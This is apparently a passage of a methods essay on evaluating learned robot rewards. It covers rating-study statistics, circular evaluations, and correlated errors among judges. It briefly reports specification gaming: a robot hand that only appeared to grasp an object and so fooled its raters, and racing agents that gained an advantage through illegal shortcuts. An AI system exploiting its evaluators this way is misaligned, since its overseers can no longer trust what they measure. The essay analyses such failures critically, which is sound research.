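### A score as evidence of what the expert wanted

If tuning only settles some of what a formula says, the rest should not count as the expert's considered opinion. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a method. They treat a designed reward as evidence about the designer's intention, and only in the situations the designer had in mind. Their model assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in those situations:

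$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote down, and $w^*$ for the weights that would express the real intention. $\tilde M$ is the training environment, which the designer wrote the reward for. $\phi(\xi)$ lists the relevant features of what the agent does there when it follows $\tilde w$, such as steps on grass. The number $\beta$ represents how skilled the designer is. The method works backwards from $\tilde w$ to a range of possible intentions. If two of them would lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, it treats them as about equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

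Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that should reach a target and keep off the grass. The designer's map had only dirt and grass, but the robot's new map also had lava. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot could work out that the original map contained no information about lava. It then planned for the worst case among the rewards the designer might plausibly have intended, and mostly went around the lava. The drawback is that such a robot would also avoid a pot of gold that nobody had mentioned.

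Participants in Booth and colleagues' study made the kind of mistake that this view predicts. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model designers' errors as random, while many of Booth's participants made the same error of rating states without regard to how rewards add up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such systematic errors as a problem for later work.

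For an expert-tuned score, the same reasoning suggests scoring each robot with every version of the formula that the expert could not tell apart during tuning. In the running example, the fast run comes first whether alternating the legs is worth 20 points or 50, so the expert's choice of 20 is not evidence that the hop is better than the jog. The hop scores higher than the jog if the bonus is below 40 points and lower if it is above 40, so the score doesn't settle which is better. Standing still comes last in every version.

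## What does a small human rating study establish?

Anyone who watches one robot jog and another hop can tell without a formula which looks more like running. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks like this, where people can recognise the right behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it. For instance, most people can recognise a good backflip by a one-legged robot, though nobody can show the robot how to do one.

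People also notice faults that nobody thought to include in a score. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied programs that alter a video according to a written instruction, such as changing someone's clothes. They scored the edited videos with a formula that gave credit for similarity between neighbouring frames. Then they damaged the videos by repeating frames, which removes some or all of the movement. In 97% of cases a damaged version got the highest score, because a repeated frame is identical to its neighbour. People gave 96% of their votes to the undamaged video even when the damage was mildest, with every second frame replaced by a copy of the one before.

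Ma and colleagues report a similar case from robotics. The running humanoid they trained with a person's comments was about a quarter slower than the one from their automatic search (5.58 against 7.53 on the simulator's measure of forward velocity), but 15 of the 20 viewers preferred it.

### How much 15 out of 20 can show

If viewers had no preference and chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time, so the result is barely significant by the usual 5% standard. If one more viewer had chosen the faster robot, the split would have been 14 to 6, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance about 12% of the time.

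A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives a range for the share of all similar viewers who would prefer the slower robot. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ viewers, a standard formula is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence ($z = 1.96$), 15 out of 20 gives a range of about 53% to 89%. Viewers might therefore be almost evenly divided, or almost nine in ten might prefer the slower robot.

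Researchers can also work out beforehand how many comparisons they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference $p$ at the 5% level, they need roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. This comes to 20 if the true preference is 80%, 47 if it is 70% and 194 if it is 60%. Ten viewers who make one comparison each would detect a 70% preference only about 15% of the time. A study of that size can confirm an obvious difference, but if it finds no difference, that means very little.

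Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they do find. With 20 viewers, a result has to reach 75% to be significant, so if the true preference is 70%, every significant result will overstate it.

### Ten people watching one robot

Ma and colleagues showed all 20 viewers the same two videos. The interval of 53% to 89% therefore accounts for chance variation in the viewers but not in the videos. Another rollout of the same policy might have included a stumble. Training again on the same reward might have produced a different gait, and another search might have found a different reward.

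The right sample size depends on the claim. If the claim is that people prefer one particular robot to another, the sample size is the number of viewers. If the claim is that one reward produces better robots than another, it is the number of separately trained robots, however many people watch each one. If the claim is about a method that searches for rewards, it is the number of separate searches. The ten participants in Mahesheka and colleagues' study may have seen only one clip per method for each task. If so, they gave ten ratings of one policy, which is much weaker evidence about the reward than one rating each of ten policies.

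Suppose raters give marks from 0 to 5 to robots from $S$ training runs, with $V$ videos of each robot, $R$ raters and $N$ marks in total. If each rater gives the same number of marks and each video gets the same number, the variance of the average mark is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{video}}}{SV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{N}$$

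Each $\sigma$ is the typical size of the differences from one source: training runs, videos of the same robot, how strict the raters are, and everything else. Adding raters shrinks only the last two terms. The table shows the effect for invented but plausible values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 marks.

| Design | Marks collected | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 1 video, 10 raters | 10 | 0.75 |
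| 1 robot, 1 video, 100 raters | 100 | 0.72 |
| 5 robots, 1 video each, 10 raters who each watch one video | 10 | 0.39 |
| 5 robots, 1 video each, 10 raters who watch all five | 50 | 0.37 |

Ninety extra raters barely improve the first design. Spreading the same ten marks over five robots cuts the error almost in half.

If every rater marks both methods, a strict rater lowers both averages equally, so most of the difference between raters cancels out of the comparison. The differences between training runs remain. A simple way to account for them is to average all the marks for each robot, then compare those averages, using the number of robots as the sample size. This standard is demanding when there are few robots. If raters compare five pairs and one method wins all five, the result still misses the 5% threshold, because a sweep by either method would happen by chance about 6% of the time,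 whereas six wins out of six would pass.

Some studies look much smaller when we count robots or videos instead of raters or answers. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), 46 people each judged ten pairs of clips, which gave 460 answers but only two pairs for each of the five tasks. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot* (2023), 51 people rated three ways of walking from one video of each.

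*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) instead used one rater and many rollouts. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to take up poses such as kneeling. The reward came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The rater labelled 100 rollouts for each of eight poses, counting a rollout as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. For five of the poses, all 100 rollouts succeeded. The Wilson interval for that result starts at 96%, so these five policies were clearly reliable.

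The 100 rollouts for each pose came from a single policy, the one with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. They show that a robot can learn to kneel from a CLIP reward, but not how often a new training run would succeed.

### Marks or choices

Mahesheka and colleagues asked for marks from 0 to 5, while Ma and colleagues asked viewers to choose between two videos. Marks have the advantage of showing whether a robot is any good, since a robot with a poor gait can win every comparison if its rivals are worse.

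Marks from different people are hard to compare because people use the scale differently. Suppose Anna gives one robot a 4 and another a 3, while Ben gives the same robots a 2 and a 1. They agree that the first robot is better by one mark. But if Ben rates only the first robot and Anna only the second, the first gets a 2 and the second a 3, so the second wrongly appears better. Asking people to choose between the two robots avoids this problem because each person compares them by their own standard.

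Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they gave absolute scores, especially for simulated robots. They report this from experience and give no measurements. Comparisons can take more work than scores. With five methods and five tasks, a rater gives 25 scores to rate one clip of each method on each task, but makes 50 choices to compare every pair of methods on each task.

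Li and colleagues showed raters two videos side by side and asked whether one was clearly better, somewhat better, or about the same as the other. This records the strength of a preference without asking for an absolute score. But they then reduced the answers to a simple choice and dropped the "about the same" answers. Dropping ties can make a preference look stronger than it is. If 60 of 100 people see no difference and the rest split 30 to 10, the reported preference is 75%, although only 30% of all raters preferred the winner.

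### The answer depends on the question

Ma and colleagues gave their search the task of making the humanoid run as fast as possible, and by that standard the faster robot was better. Viewers were asked only which video they preferred, and most chose the slower robot. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable, which may well be why viewers preferred it. But viewers who just liked its style would have voted the same way, so the result doesn't show that people judged it safer.

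Mahesheka and colleagues asked raters how similar each robot's motion was to the motion in the video. For the running humanoid, this covers gait but not speed, so a robot with a perfect gait at half the speed could reasonably get a 5. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, raters chose which of two clips looked more "natural" and "human-like". This tests style well, but a robot could be chosen while failing at its task.

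In the study of three gaits, 51 raters answered two questions about the same videos. The first gait scored 4.0 for natural-looking motion and the second scored 3.6. For coordination between the legs and upper body, they scored 3.6 and 3.4. The researchers concluded that the first gait was more natural and that both were equally well coordinated. The second conclusion is doubtful, because the first gait also led on coordination, and that lead was only 0.2 smaller than its lead on naturalness. The researchers also call these figures medians, but the median of 51 whole-number ratings is a whole number. The figures may be means, or the raters may have been able to give fractions.

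Changing the question can change people's answers even when their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose one clip shows a car that makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and another shows a car that makes three moves towards the goal and collects none. The first car has the higher score so far, −1 against −3. The second has made better decisions, because it is now six moves closer to the goal than the first. A viewer could sensibly prefer either clip, depending on whether they judge the car's score so far or how well it drove.

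Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one way of judging or the other. Showing people the relevant numbers and training them beforehand both worked well. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, statistically significant only in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one way of judging, possibly because they were tired. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from this and earlier research that such judgements are closer to survey answers than to readings of a fixed preference. Researchers should therefore publish the exact question used in a rating study, as they would for a survey, and ask separately about style, success and safety if all three matter.

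### What a video hides

People rating a robot's behavior on screen cannot see some things that matter, such as energy use and joint forces. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces, and a rating study could not have shown whether that made the robots wasteful or likely to damage themselves.

People can misjudge even visible qualities. In *The Role of Human-in-the-Loop Preferences in Reward Function Learning for Humanoid Tasks*, a volunteer watched videos of six humanoids and compared the better ones by running speed. The volunteer picked a robot with a task score of 4.520 over one with 5.937, which is about 30% higher. This is one choice by one person, but it suggests that a formula measures speed better than a person does.

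Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time to understand what was happening in a very short clip. They suspect that confusing clips of one to two seconds were one reason their agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Longer clips give more context, but raters watching a ten-second clip still won't see a robot fall after twelve seconds.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If a robot falls in one rollout out of 50, there is an 82% chance that ten randomly chosen rollouts will contain no fall. If $n$ independent rollouts contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For the 100 successful rollouts of Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling robot, that limit is 3%. For ten rollouts, the exact limit is 26%. Showing the same ten rollouts to more people doesn't lower that limit, and the calculation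 doesn't apply if the researchers picked the clips by hand.

Behaviour can also look right from only one angle. In OpenAI's experiment, a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. The raters' choices supplied the reward, so training favoured any behaviour that convinced them, whether or not the hand held the object. A study that only rates finished robots avoids this risk unless the reward came from a model that watched through the same camera. In that case, the viewers may fall for the same illusion as the model. A second camera angle would help, as would a record of whether the hand touched the object, which a simulator can easily provide.

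The camera can also make a task harder to judge. In the humanoid simulator that Rocamonde and colleagues used, the camera normally moves with the robot. They fixed it in place because the moving view could make some poses impossible to evaluate.

### Who does the rating

In Rocamonde and colleagues' study, one of the researchers, who had also helped run the experiments, labelled the rollouts. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure was very basic and "might be biased", and they published videos so that readers could judge for themselves.

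How much this matters depends on how much room the rater had for interpretation. The rater used written criteria: a kneeling robot had to have both knees on the floor without losing its balance, and crossed arms didn't count if the hands only touched. A question such as "how much does this look like a spider?" would give a hopeful researcher much more freedom. The rater was also evidently willing to record failures, since two of the eight poses got a success rate of 0%.

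Even with written criteria, small choices can affect the result. The rater sorted the rollouts into five levels, from 0% to 100% of the time in the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues define success in one part of the paper as holding the pose at least half the time, and in another part as more than half. The 64% success rate for the hands-on-hips pose could depend on which definition they applied.

The rater could also see which experiment a rollout came from. In one comparison, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of rollouts with the simulator's original colours and in 91% with more realistic ones, and the colours were visible in the videos. Bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap under a strict rule about knees, but it could easily produce a gap of five or ten percentage points. Rendering every rollout in the same colours for the rater would have removed the problem.

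Ma and colleagues' student viewers had no such stake in the result, but outsiders may lack the expertise to judge some behaviors. Most people can tell whether a walk looks natural, but judging whether it would wear out a robot's joints requires an engineer's knowledge.

### Checking the raters

Li and colleagues designed their study more carefully. They recruited 25 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged about 20 of the 100 pairs of videos, so every pair received five votes, 500 in total. The order was random, and raters had to watch each video for at least five seconds. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers added two pairs with obvious answers, such as a normal video against a black screen, and everyone passed.

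As a control, ten of the pairs contained two undamaged videos produced by the same editing program. If the votes in these pairs had still gone overwhelmingly to the video listed first in the data, something other than damage would have been influencing them. The first video got 62% of the votes, with a 95% interval of 48% to 74%, which is consistent with an even split. When one video was damaged, the undamaged one got 96% to 100% of the votes, depending on the kind of damage.

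The interval for the control is probably too narrow. It matches the Wilson formula for 50 independent votes, but those votes concern only ten pairs, and people who watch the same pair tend to agree. If all five votes on each pair were always the same, the study would effectively have ten observations, and the interval would run from about 33% to 84%. The correct width is somewhere between these two. Even the wider interval is well below 96%, so the main result holds. But if the undamaged videos had won only 65% of the votes, the control could not have ruled out that they would have won that share even if no videos had been damaged.

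Studies of learned rewards could easily include a similar control by showing raters two robots trained separately on the same reward. If raters often strongly prefer one of these robots, a similar preference between robots trained on different rewards may only reflect luck in training.

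## When does an evaluation assume what it sets out to test?

An evaluation is *circular* if its result already depends on the thing researchers want to test. For example, if someone picks the robots for a rating study because they look right, the raters will mostly agree that they do, whether or not the method behind them is any good. Such a study shows little, even if it is large and has good controls.

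An evaluation is circular if the method would have scored well even with a wrong learned reward. The same result can be circular for one claim and good evidence for another. For example, a search might try 80 rewards for a humanoid, keep the one that produces the fastest robot, and report that robot's speed. That speed is good evidence that the search can find rewards that make a robot fast, because all 80 robots might have been slow. It doesn't test whether the reward makes the robot run like a person, because a reward that made the robot hop at high speed would have done just as well.

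### Choosing rewards by the measure that is later reported

The Eureka search of Ma and colleagues closely resembles this example. In each round, it keeps the reward that scores highest on the fitness function $F$, and the language model writes new versions of that reward, for instance by changing a weight, rewriting a term or adding one. At the end, the search returns the reward with the highest $F$ from any round, and Ma and colleagues report the $F$ scores of robots trained on it.

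Their defence is that $F$ is the task by definition. They took over a formal problem from earlier research, in which the aim is to find

$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward functions, and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm produces when it trains on $R$ in the simulated world $M$. If the problem is defined this way, a higher $F$ is success, and there is no need to ask whether $F$ measures the right thing.

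The defence works well for 20 of the 29 tasks, in which a pair of robot hands has to do something such as pass an object between them. For these tasks, $F$ records only whether the hands succeeded, which is very close to what anyone would want. The defence works less well for the running humanoid, because its $F$ ignores gait. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not fully match what people intend.

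Selection also favours luck. Suppose $n$ rewards are equally good, but chance moves each measured score up or down by a typical amount $\sigma$. The highest score will then exceed the true one by about

$$\sigma \, m_n, \quad \text{with } m_{10} \approx 1.5 \text{ and } m_{80} \approx 2.4$$

If the true score is 50 and $\sigma$ is 10, the best of 80 rewards will appear to score about 74. Ma and colleagues avoided this error by training five new robots on the final reward and averaging their results.

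Within each of those five runs, however, they took the best of ten checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training. They did this for every method, which is fair if all the methods' scores fluctuate equally. But if one reward's checkpoint scores vary independently by 5 points and another's by 10, picking the best adds about 8 points to the first score and 15 to the second. The less steady reward then looks better even if both are equally good on average.

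New training runs remove the effect of luck, but they do not correct a fault in $F$. If $F$ ignores gait, all five new robots may run in the same strange way.

### A distance that the language model had already received

*Video2Reward* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapted Eureka's search to learn gaits from internet videos. A pose tracker marks the joints of a dog or a person in the video, and the language model receives their paths as coordinates. The model writes a batch of rewards, and the search selects the best one by a measure called training success. For the four-legged ANYmal, this is how closely the robot follows target velocities, and for the humanoid, it is how fast the robot moves towards a target.

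The selected robot's joint paths then go through *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time to align them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance between them. The language model receives this distance for each joint before it writes the next batch.

Zeng and colleagues report results on both measures. Their method's normalised success score was 37.6% higher than Eureka's for ANYmal and 11.1% higher for the humanoid. Both methods selected rewards by training success, so neither had an unfair advantage, but training success covers only velocity.

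The distances are more relevant to gait. Lower values mean that the robot moved more like the animal or person in the video:

| Reward | ANYmal, ambling | ANYmal, running | Humanoid, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 26.4 | 64.1 | 8.7 |
| Eureka | 34.2 | 94.5 | 8.2 |
| Eureka, told to move like a real dog or human | 44.7 | 130.4 | 8.3 |
| Video2Reward | 17.3 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

This comparison favours Video2Reward, because only its language model received the distances during the search. Video2Reward could still have come out worse, because the model might have failed to use the distances and the search never selected a reward by them.

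Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that kept the video but left out the distance feedback. For ambling, its distance was 20.4, so it achieved about four-fifths of the full method's improvement over Eureka. They list a second result, 60.1, under the humanoid, but that column is probably mislabeled, because its values for Eureka and the full method (94.5 and 28.1) are exactly those of the running ANYmal in the main comparison. If so, the version without feedback achieved about half of the improvement for running, and they report no such test for the humanoid, where Video2Reward's lead was smallest.

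Much of the improvement therefore came from the video itself. But even without the feedback, the language model received the same joint paths that Zeng and colleagues used to measure the distance. If the tracker had confused the dog's left and right legs, a robot that copied the mistake would have scored better.

### Tuning with a reward that should be unavailable

Researchers can also use the evaluation measure to make choices before the main experiment. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns from demonstrations, usually because no reward is available. Someone must still choose the algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that most researchers in this field choose these settings using the true reward. They call this unrealistic, since anyone who had that reward could train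 the agent on it directly.

The practice has continued. For *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), researchers evaluated each candidate setting ten times during training and passed the highest average reward to a program that searched for better settings. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, provide a more direct case. They score demonstrations by how well the robot coordinates its joints, on the theory that skilled movement relies on a few coordinated patterns:

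$$\xi = \log \zeta + \eta \log \bar\sigma$$

Here $\zeta$ measures coordination and $\bar\sigma$ measures how much the robot moves, so that standing still doesn't get a high score. The weight $\eta$ balances the two. The method doesn't use the true reward in training, but Tanaka and colleagues chose the $\eta$ that gave the highest correlation with the true reward. They then report that their rewards correlate strongly with the true reward. Adjusting one weight probably can't produce a strong correlation by itself, but a user without the true reward would have to guess $\eta$.

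Tuning with the true reward is defensible for testing how well each algorithm could do with good settings. Every algorithm gets the same help, although those with more settings to adjust may benefit more. The results are not defensible as evidence of how well an algorithm would do for someone who has only demonstrations. Hussenot and colleagues studied the demonstrations-only case with more than 10,000 agents in nine environments. They found that the choice of settings matters a lot, but that substitutes for the true reward often lead to good enough settings.

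The same problem arises in choosing a checkpoint. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks checkpoints by comparing the actions each one proposes with those in recordings of successful runs, which avoids testing every checkpoint on a robot. Across eight simulated tasks, its rankings had an average correlation with rankings by actual success of 0.80 with settings tuned to each task and 0.69 with the same settings for every task.

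Kim and colleagues do not explain how they tuned the settings. If they used the success rates, the tuning required the trials that the method is meant to save, and 0.69 is a better guide to what a new user can expect. Tuning does not explain the method's whole advantage, though, because the best rival method averaged only about 0.48.

### Pass marks from a competitor

A competing agent can also determine how success is measured. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for a car in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. (Michel Ma is not the Yecheng Jason Ma of Eureka.) The car had to win races while following the rules and driving fairly. In each round, a VLM picked the best of five trained agents, and one of the researchers commented on its driving. The agent to beat was GT Sophy, which outraces top human players. Experts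 had refined its reward over a long time.

Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. It counted as finishing last if it spent too long touching other cars or driving off the track. To set these limits, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained five GT Sophy agents and used the highest collision time and the highest off-track time among them. None of the five could therefore exceed the limits, and they acknowledge that this biases the evaluation in favour of GT Sophy.

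To estimate the possible bias, suppose a sixth GT Sophy agent had been trained. It would have had a one-in-six chance of a higher collision time than the other five, and the same chance of a higher off-track time, so it would have broken at least one limit between 17% and 33% of the time. A new agent that drives exactly as cleanly as GT Sophy runs the same risk, but the original five cannot break limits set by their own highest times.

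They ran the search ten times with each version of the system:

| Agent | Searches within the limits | Searches that beat GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Comments from a language model instead of a person | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | all, by definition | – | 318 m |
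| Expert human player | – | – | 549 m |

The bias works against the new agents, so their successes are more convincing. It would matter more if GT Sophy had won every comparison, because some of the new agents might then have lost only because they broke a limit. The limits were also a real obstacle, because seven of the ten searches without a person's comments failed to meet them. However, the 243 metres is the best result from ten searches, so a single search would usually do worse.

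Using a respected agent to set the level of such limits is reasonable, because nobody has an agreed number for fair driving, but that doesn't justify the choice of what to limit. All 200 rewards the full system wrote included terms for collisions and for leaving the track, so the agents trained to avoid roughly what the limits measure. Neither limit would reveal a car that blocks others unfairly without touching them. The researchers began measuring off-track time because some agents had gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts. Other kinds of unfair driving could remain unmeasured until someone notices them.

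### When the expert and the raters look for the same thing

An expert who tunes a score by eye stops when the robot's motion looks right. If raters then watch that robot and agree, they have mostly repeated the expert's check. Mahesheka and colleagues relied on this kind of agreement when they cited their participants' high ratings as proof that the expert's score was valid.

The raters were likely to approve of the robot trained on the score even if the score was wrong. If the error had been visible, such as a limp, the expert would have noticed it and changed the formula before any rater saw the robot. If the error had been invisible, such as ignoring strain on the motors, the raters would have missed it too.

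The confirmation still adds some evidence because the raters are not the expert who tuned the score. An expert may have unusual taste, or may have watched a robot for so long that its odd gait looks normal. Experts also stop tuning before they are fully satisfied. According to Ma and colleagues, 89% of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey considered their own rewards sub-optimal. The raters could have objected to a fault that the expert had given up on fixing.

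A harder test would check whether the score and the human raters rank robots in the same order, using robots that the expert never watched during tuning. Filming them from a new angle or on a slope would also make the test harder. The expert could not have adjusted the formula to make those robots look right, so the raters might well disagree with the score.

### Simulated raters

When a program replaces the human raters, the same known reward usually determines both the program's choices and the trained robot's score. This fairly tests whether an algorithm can recover a reward from comparisons, because one that recovers it poorly will produce a low score. But it is circular as a test of whether the algorithm captures what people want, because the program's choices always match the reward used for scoring, and people's might not.

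Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the program with real people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using ten rounds of 100 comparisons for each task. In one version, the program made the choices. In the other, 50 people judged each pair of clips and the majority decided. The table gives the robots' scores on the known reward, as a fraction of the score of a robot trained directly on it:

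| Task | Until the last round: people | Until the last round: program | After the last round: people | After the last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two versions did about equally well until the last round of comparisons, when the program's robots did better. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated raters are good enough for developing algorithms and comparing their parts, but that results at the end of training may not hold with human raters. The difference will probably be larger in studies that use individual raters, since a majority of 50 people is steadier than one person.

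Metcalf and colleagues also infer from the later gap that people's choices capture the target behaviour less well. That inference is partly circular, because the known reward defines both the program's choices and the score. If people's idea of good standing differs from what the known reward measures, a robot that stands exactly as they want will lose points. But people do seem to have made some real mistakes, because the robot that learned to walk from their choices ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once.

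People also did better than the program after the first round, when both had judged the same clips. In walking, for example, robots trained on people's choices scored 0.87, compared with 0.69 for robots trained on the program's choices. One likely reason is that people could call a tie, while the program always picked a winner, even when two clips of random flailing barely differed. This result is more convincing than the later gap because people did better on the same measure the program used to judge the clips.

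### People who shape the reward and people who judge it

Human feedback can be circular as well. If the people who choose among rewards during a search also rate the final robot, they will probably like it, because the search kept what they liked.

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, took steps to avoid this. Their search maintains several groups of rewards. GPT-4 produces new ones by changing one term of an existing reward or by combining terms from two. In each of seven rounds, ten people compared pairs of clips and ticked boxes to say what was good or bad about the behaviour. Hazra and colleagues turned the choices into *Elo ratings*, the system that chess players use. The chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$:

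$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

The search kept a new reward if its rating was at least the average of its group. For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited people who had not taken part in the search. The competitors included a version of Eureka that also used human feedback:

| Reward | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
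| REvolve with a hand-written fitness function | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a hand-written fitness function | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

An expert human driver got an Elo rating of 1586 on the driving task, just ahead of REvolve. By the Elo formula, REvolve would beat the human-feedback version of Eureka only about 54% of the time on the humanoid task and about 60% of the time on the other two. It has a clearer lead over the expert-written rewards, which it would beat about 74% of the time on all three tasks.

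Using new raters rules out the explanation that these results only show the search had learned the tastes of its original raters. But both groups used the same feedback interface. If the interface made a dangerous manoeuvre hard to see, both groups would have missed it.

Hazra and colleagues also scored the robots on the hand-written fitness functions. REvolve with human feedback scored higher than the version that had used those functions to select its rewards. This is stronger evidence than another human vote, since the human-feedback search had never used the functions and could easily have scored lower on them. However, the result comes from only two runs of each search because the training was so resource-intensive.

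Asking the same people to shape and judge a reward is reasonable if they are the only ones the robot has to please, as when someone trains a household robot to their own taste. It is not a sound way to test a claim about what people in general would prefer.

### Tracing a result back to its sources

A simple diagram makes many of these dependencies obvious. It lists everything that went into the evaluation, such as videos, scores, rewards, robots and people, and has an arrow to each item from whatever someone used to make or choose it. A reader can then trace the arrows back from the final result, once through the learned reward and once through the yardstick. Anything on both paths is a common source.

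For the velocity result in Video2Reward, the two paths are:

- **Through the reward:** target velocities → training success → choice of reward → trained robot → result
- **Through the yardstick:** target velocities → training success → result

Some common sources are harmless, such as the intended behaviour, which should influence both the reward and the yardstick. The test for any other common source is whether a mistake in it could make the method look better. A mistake in the target velocities could, because the search would select robots that repeat it, and those robots would then score higher on the yardstick.

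Tracing the arrows also shows when two measures are really one. Zeng and colleagues checked their robots against terms from rewards that experts had written. Their ANYmal robot scored 46.4 for forward and sideways velocity and 22.6 for turning, while Eureka's scored 22.6 and 13.4. These terms measure how well the robot follows its target velocities, and the search had already used that to choose the reward, though the paper presents the scores as success on measures that matter to experts. The humanoid's score for staying upright, 45.4 against 34.7, is more informative because upright posture played no direct part in the selection.

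In Mahesheka and colleagues' study, the expert's score did not influence the rewards that the VLM helped to write, because the VLM never received it. Eureka-GT, by contrast, used that score to select rewards. But the VLM, the expert and the participants all relied on the same internet clip. If a clip of a spider hid the legs on the far side, all three could approve of a robot that dragged those legs.

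## What does agreement between the score and the raters prove?

Suppose half of all trained policies show the intended behaviour, and the score and the raters each correctly pass or fail 80% of policies. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of policies and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. The probability that a policy shows the intended behaviour when both pass it is 0.64/0.68, or 94%.

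Now suppose the two yardsticks always make the same mistakes, perhaps because the expert and the raters judged every robot against the same short clip. They then agree on every policy, but a policy that both pass is good with a probability of only 80%, the same as with one yardstick. Agreement has risen from 68% to 100%, but the evidence has become weaker. If the errors are only partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5, the yardsticks agree on 84% of policies, and a policy that both pass is good with a probability of 86%.

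High agreement can also be a good sign, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how likely a policy that both measures pass is to be good. If two measures are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 90% of policies, and a policy that both pass is almost certainly good. Two measures that are each right 80% of the time also agree on about 90% if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, but a policy that both pass then has only an 83% chance of being good.

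### When ten raters count for fewer

Shared errors reduce the value of extra raters too. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges who would supply the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven developers. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, the models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Mixing developers hardly helped, and each of the three pairs of models with the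 most similar errors came from two different companies.

People did better. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But a label counted as wrong only if it differed from the majority of the 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer. Rating studies of robots have the same weakness, because a fault that nearly everyone overlooks doesn't show up in the votes.

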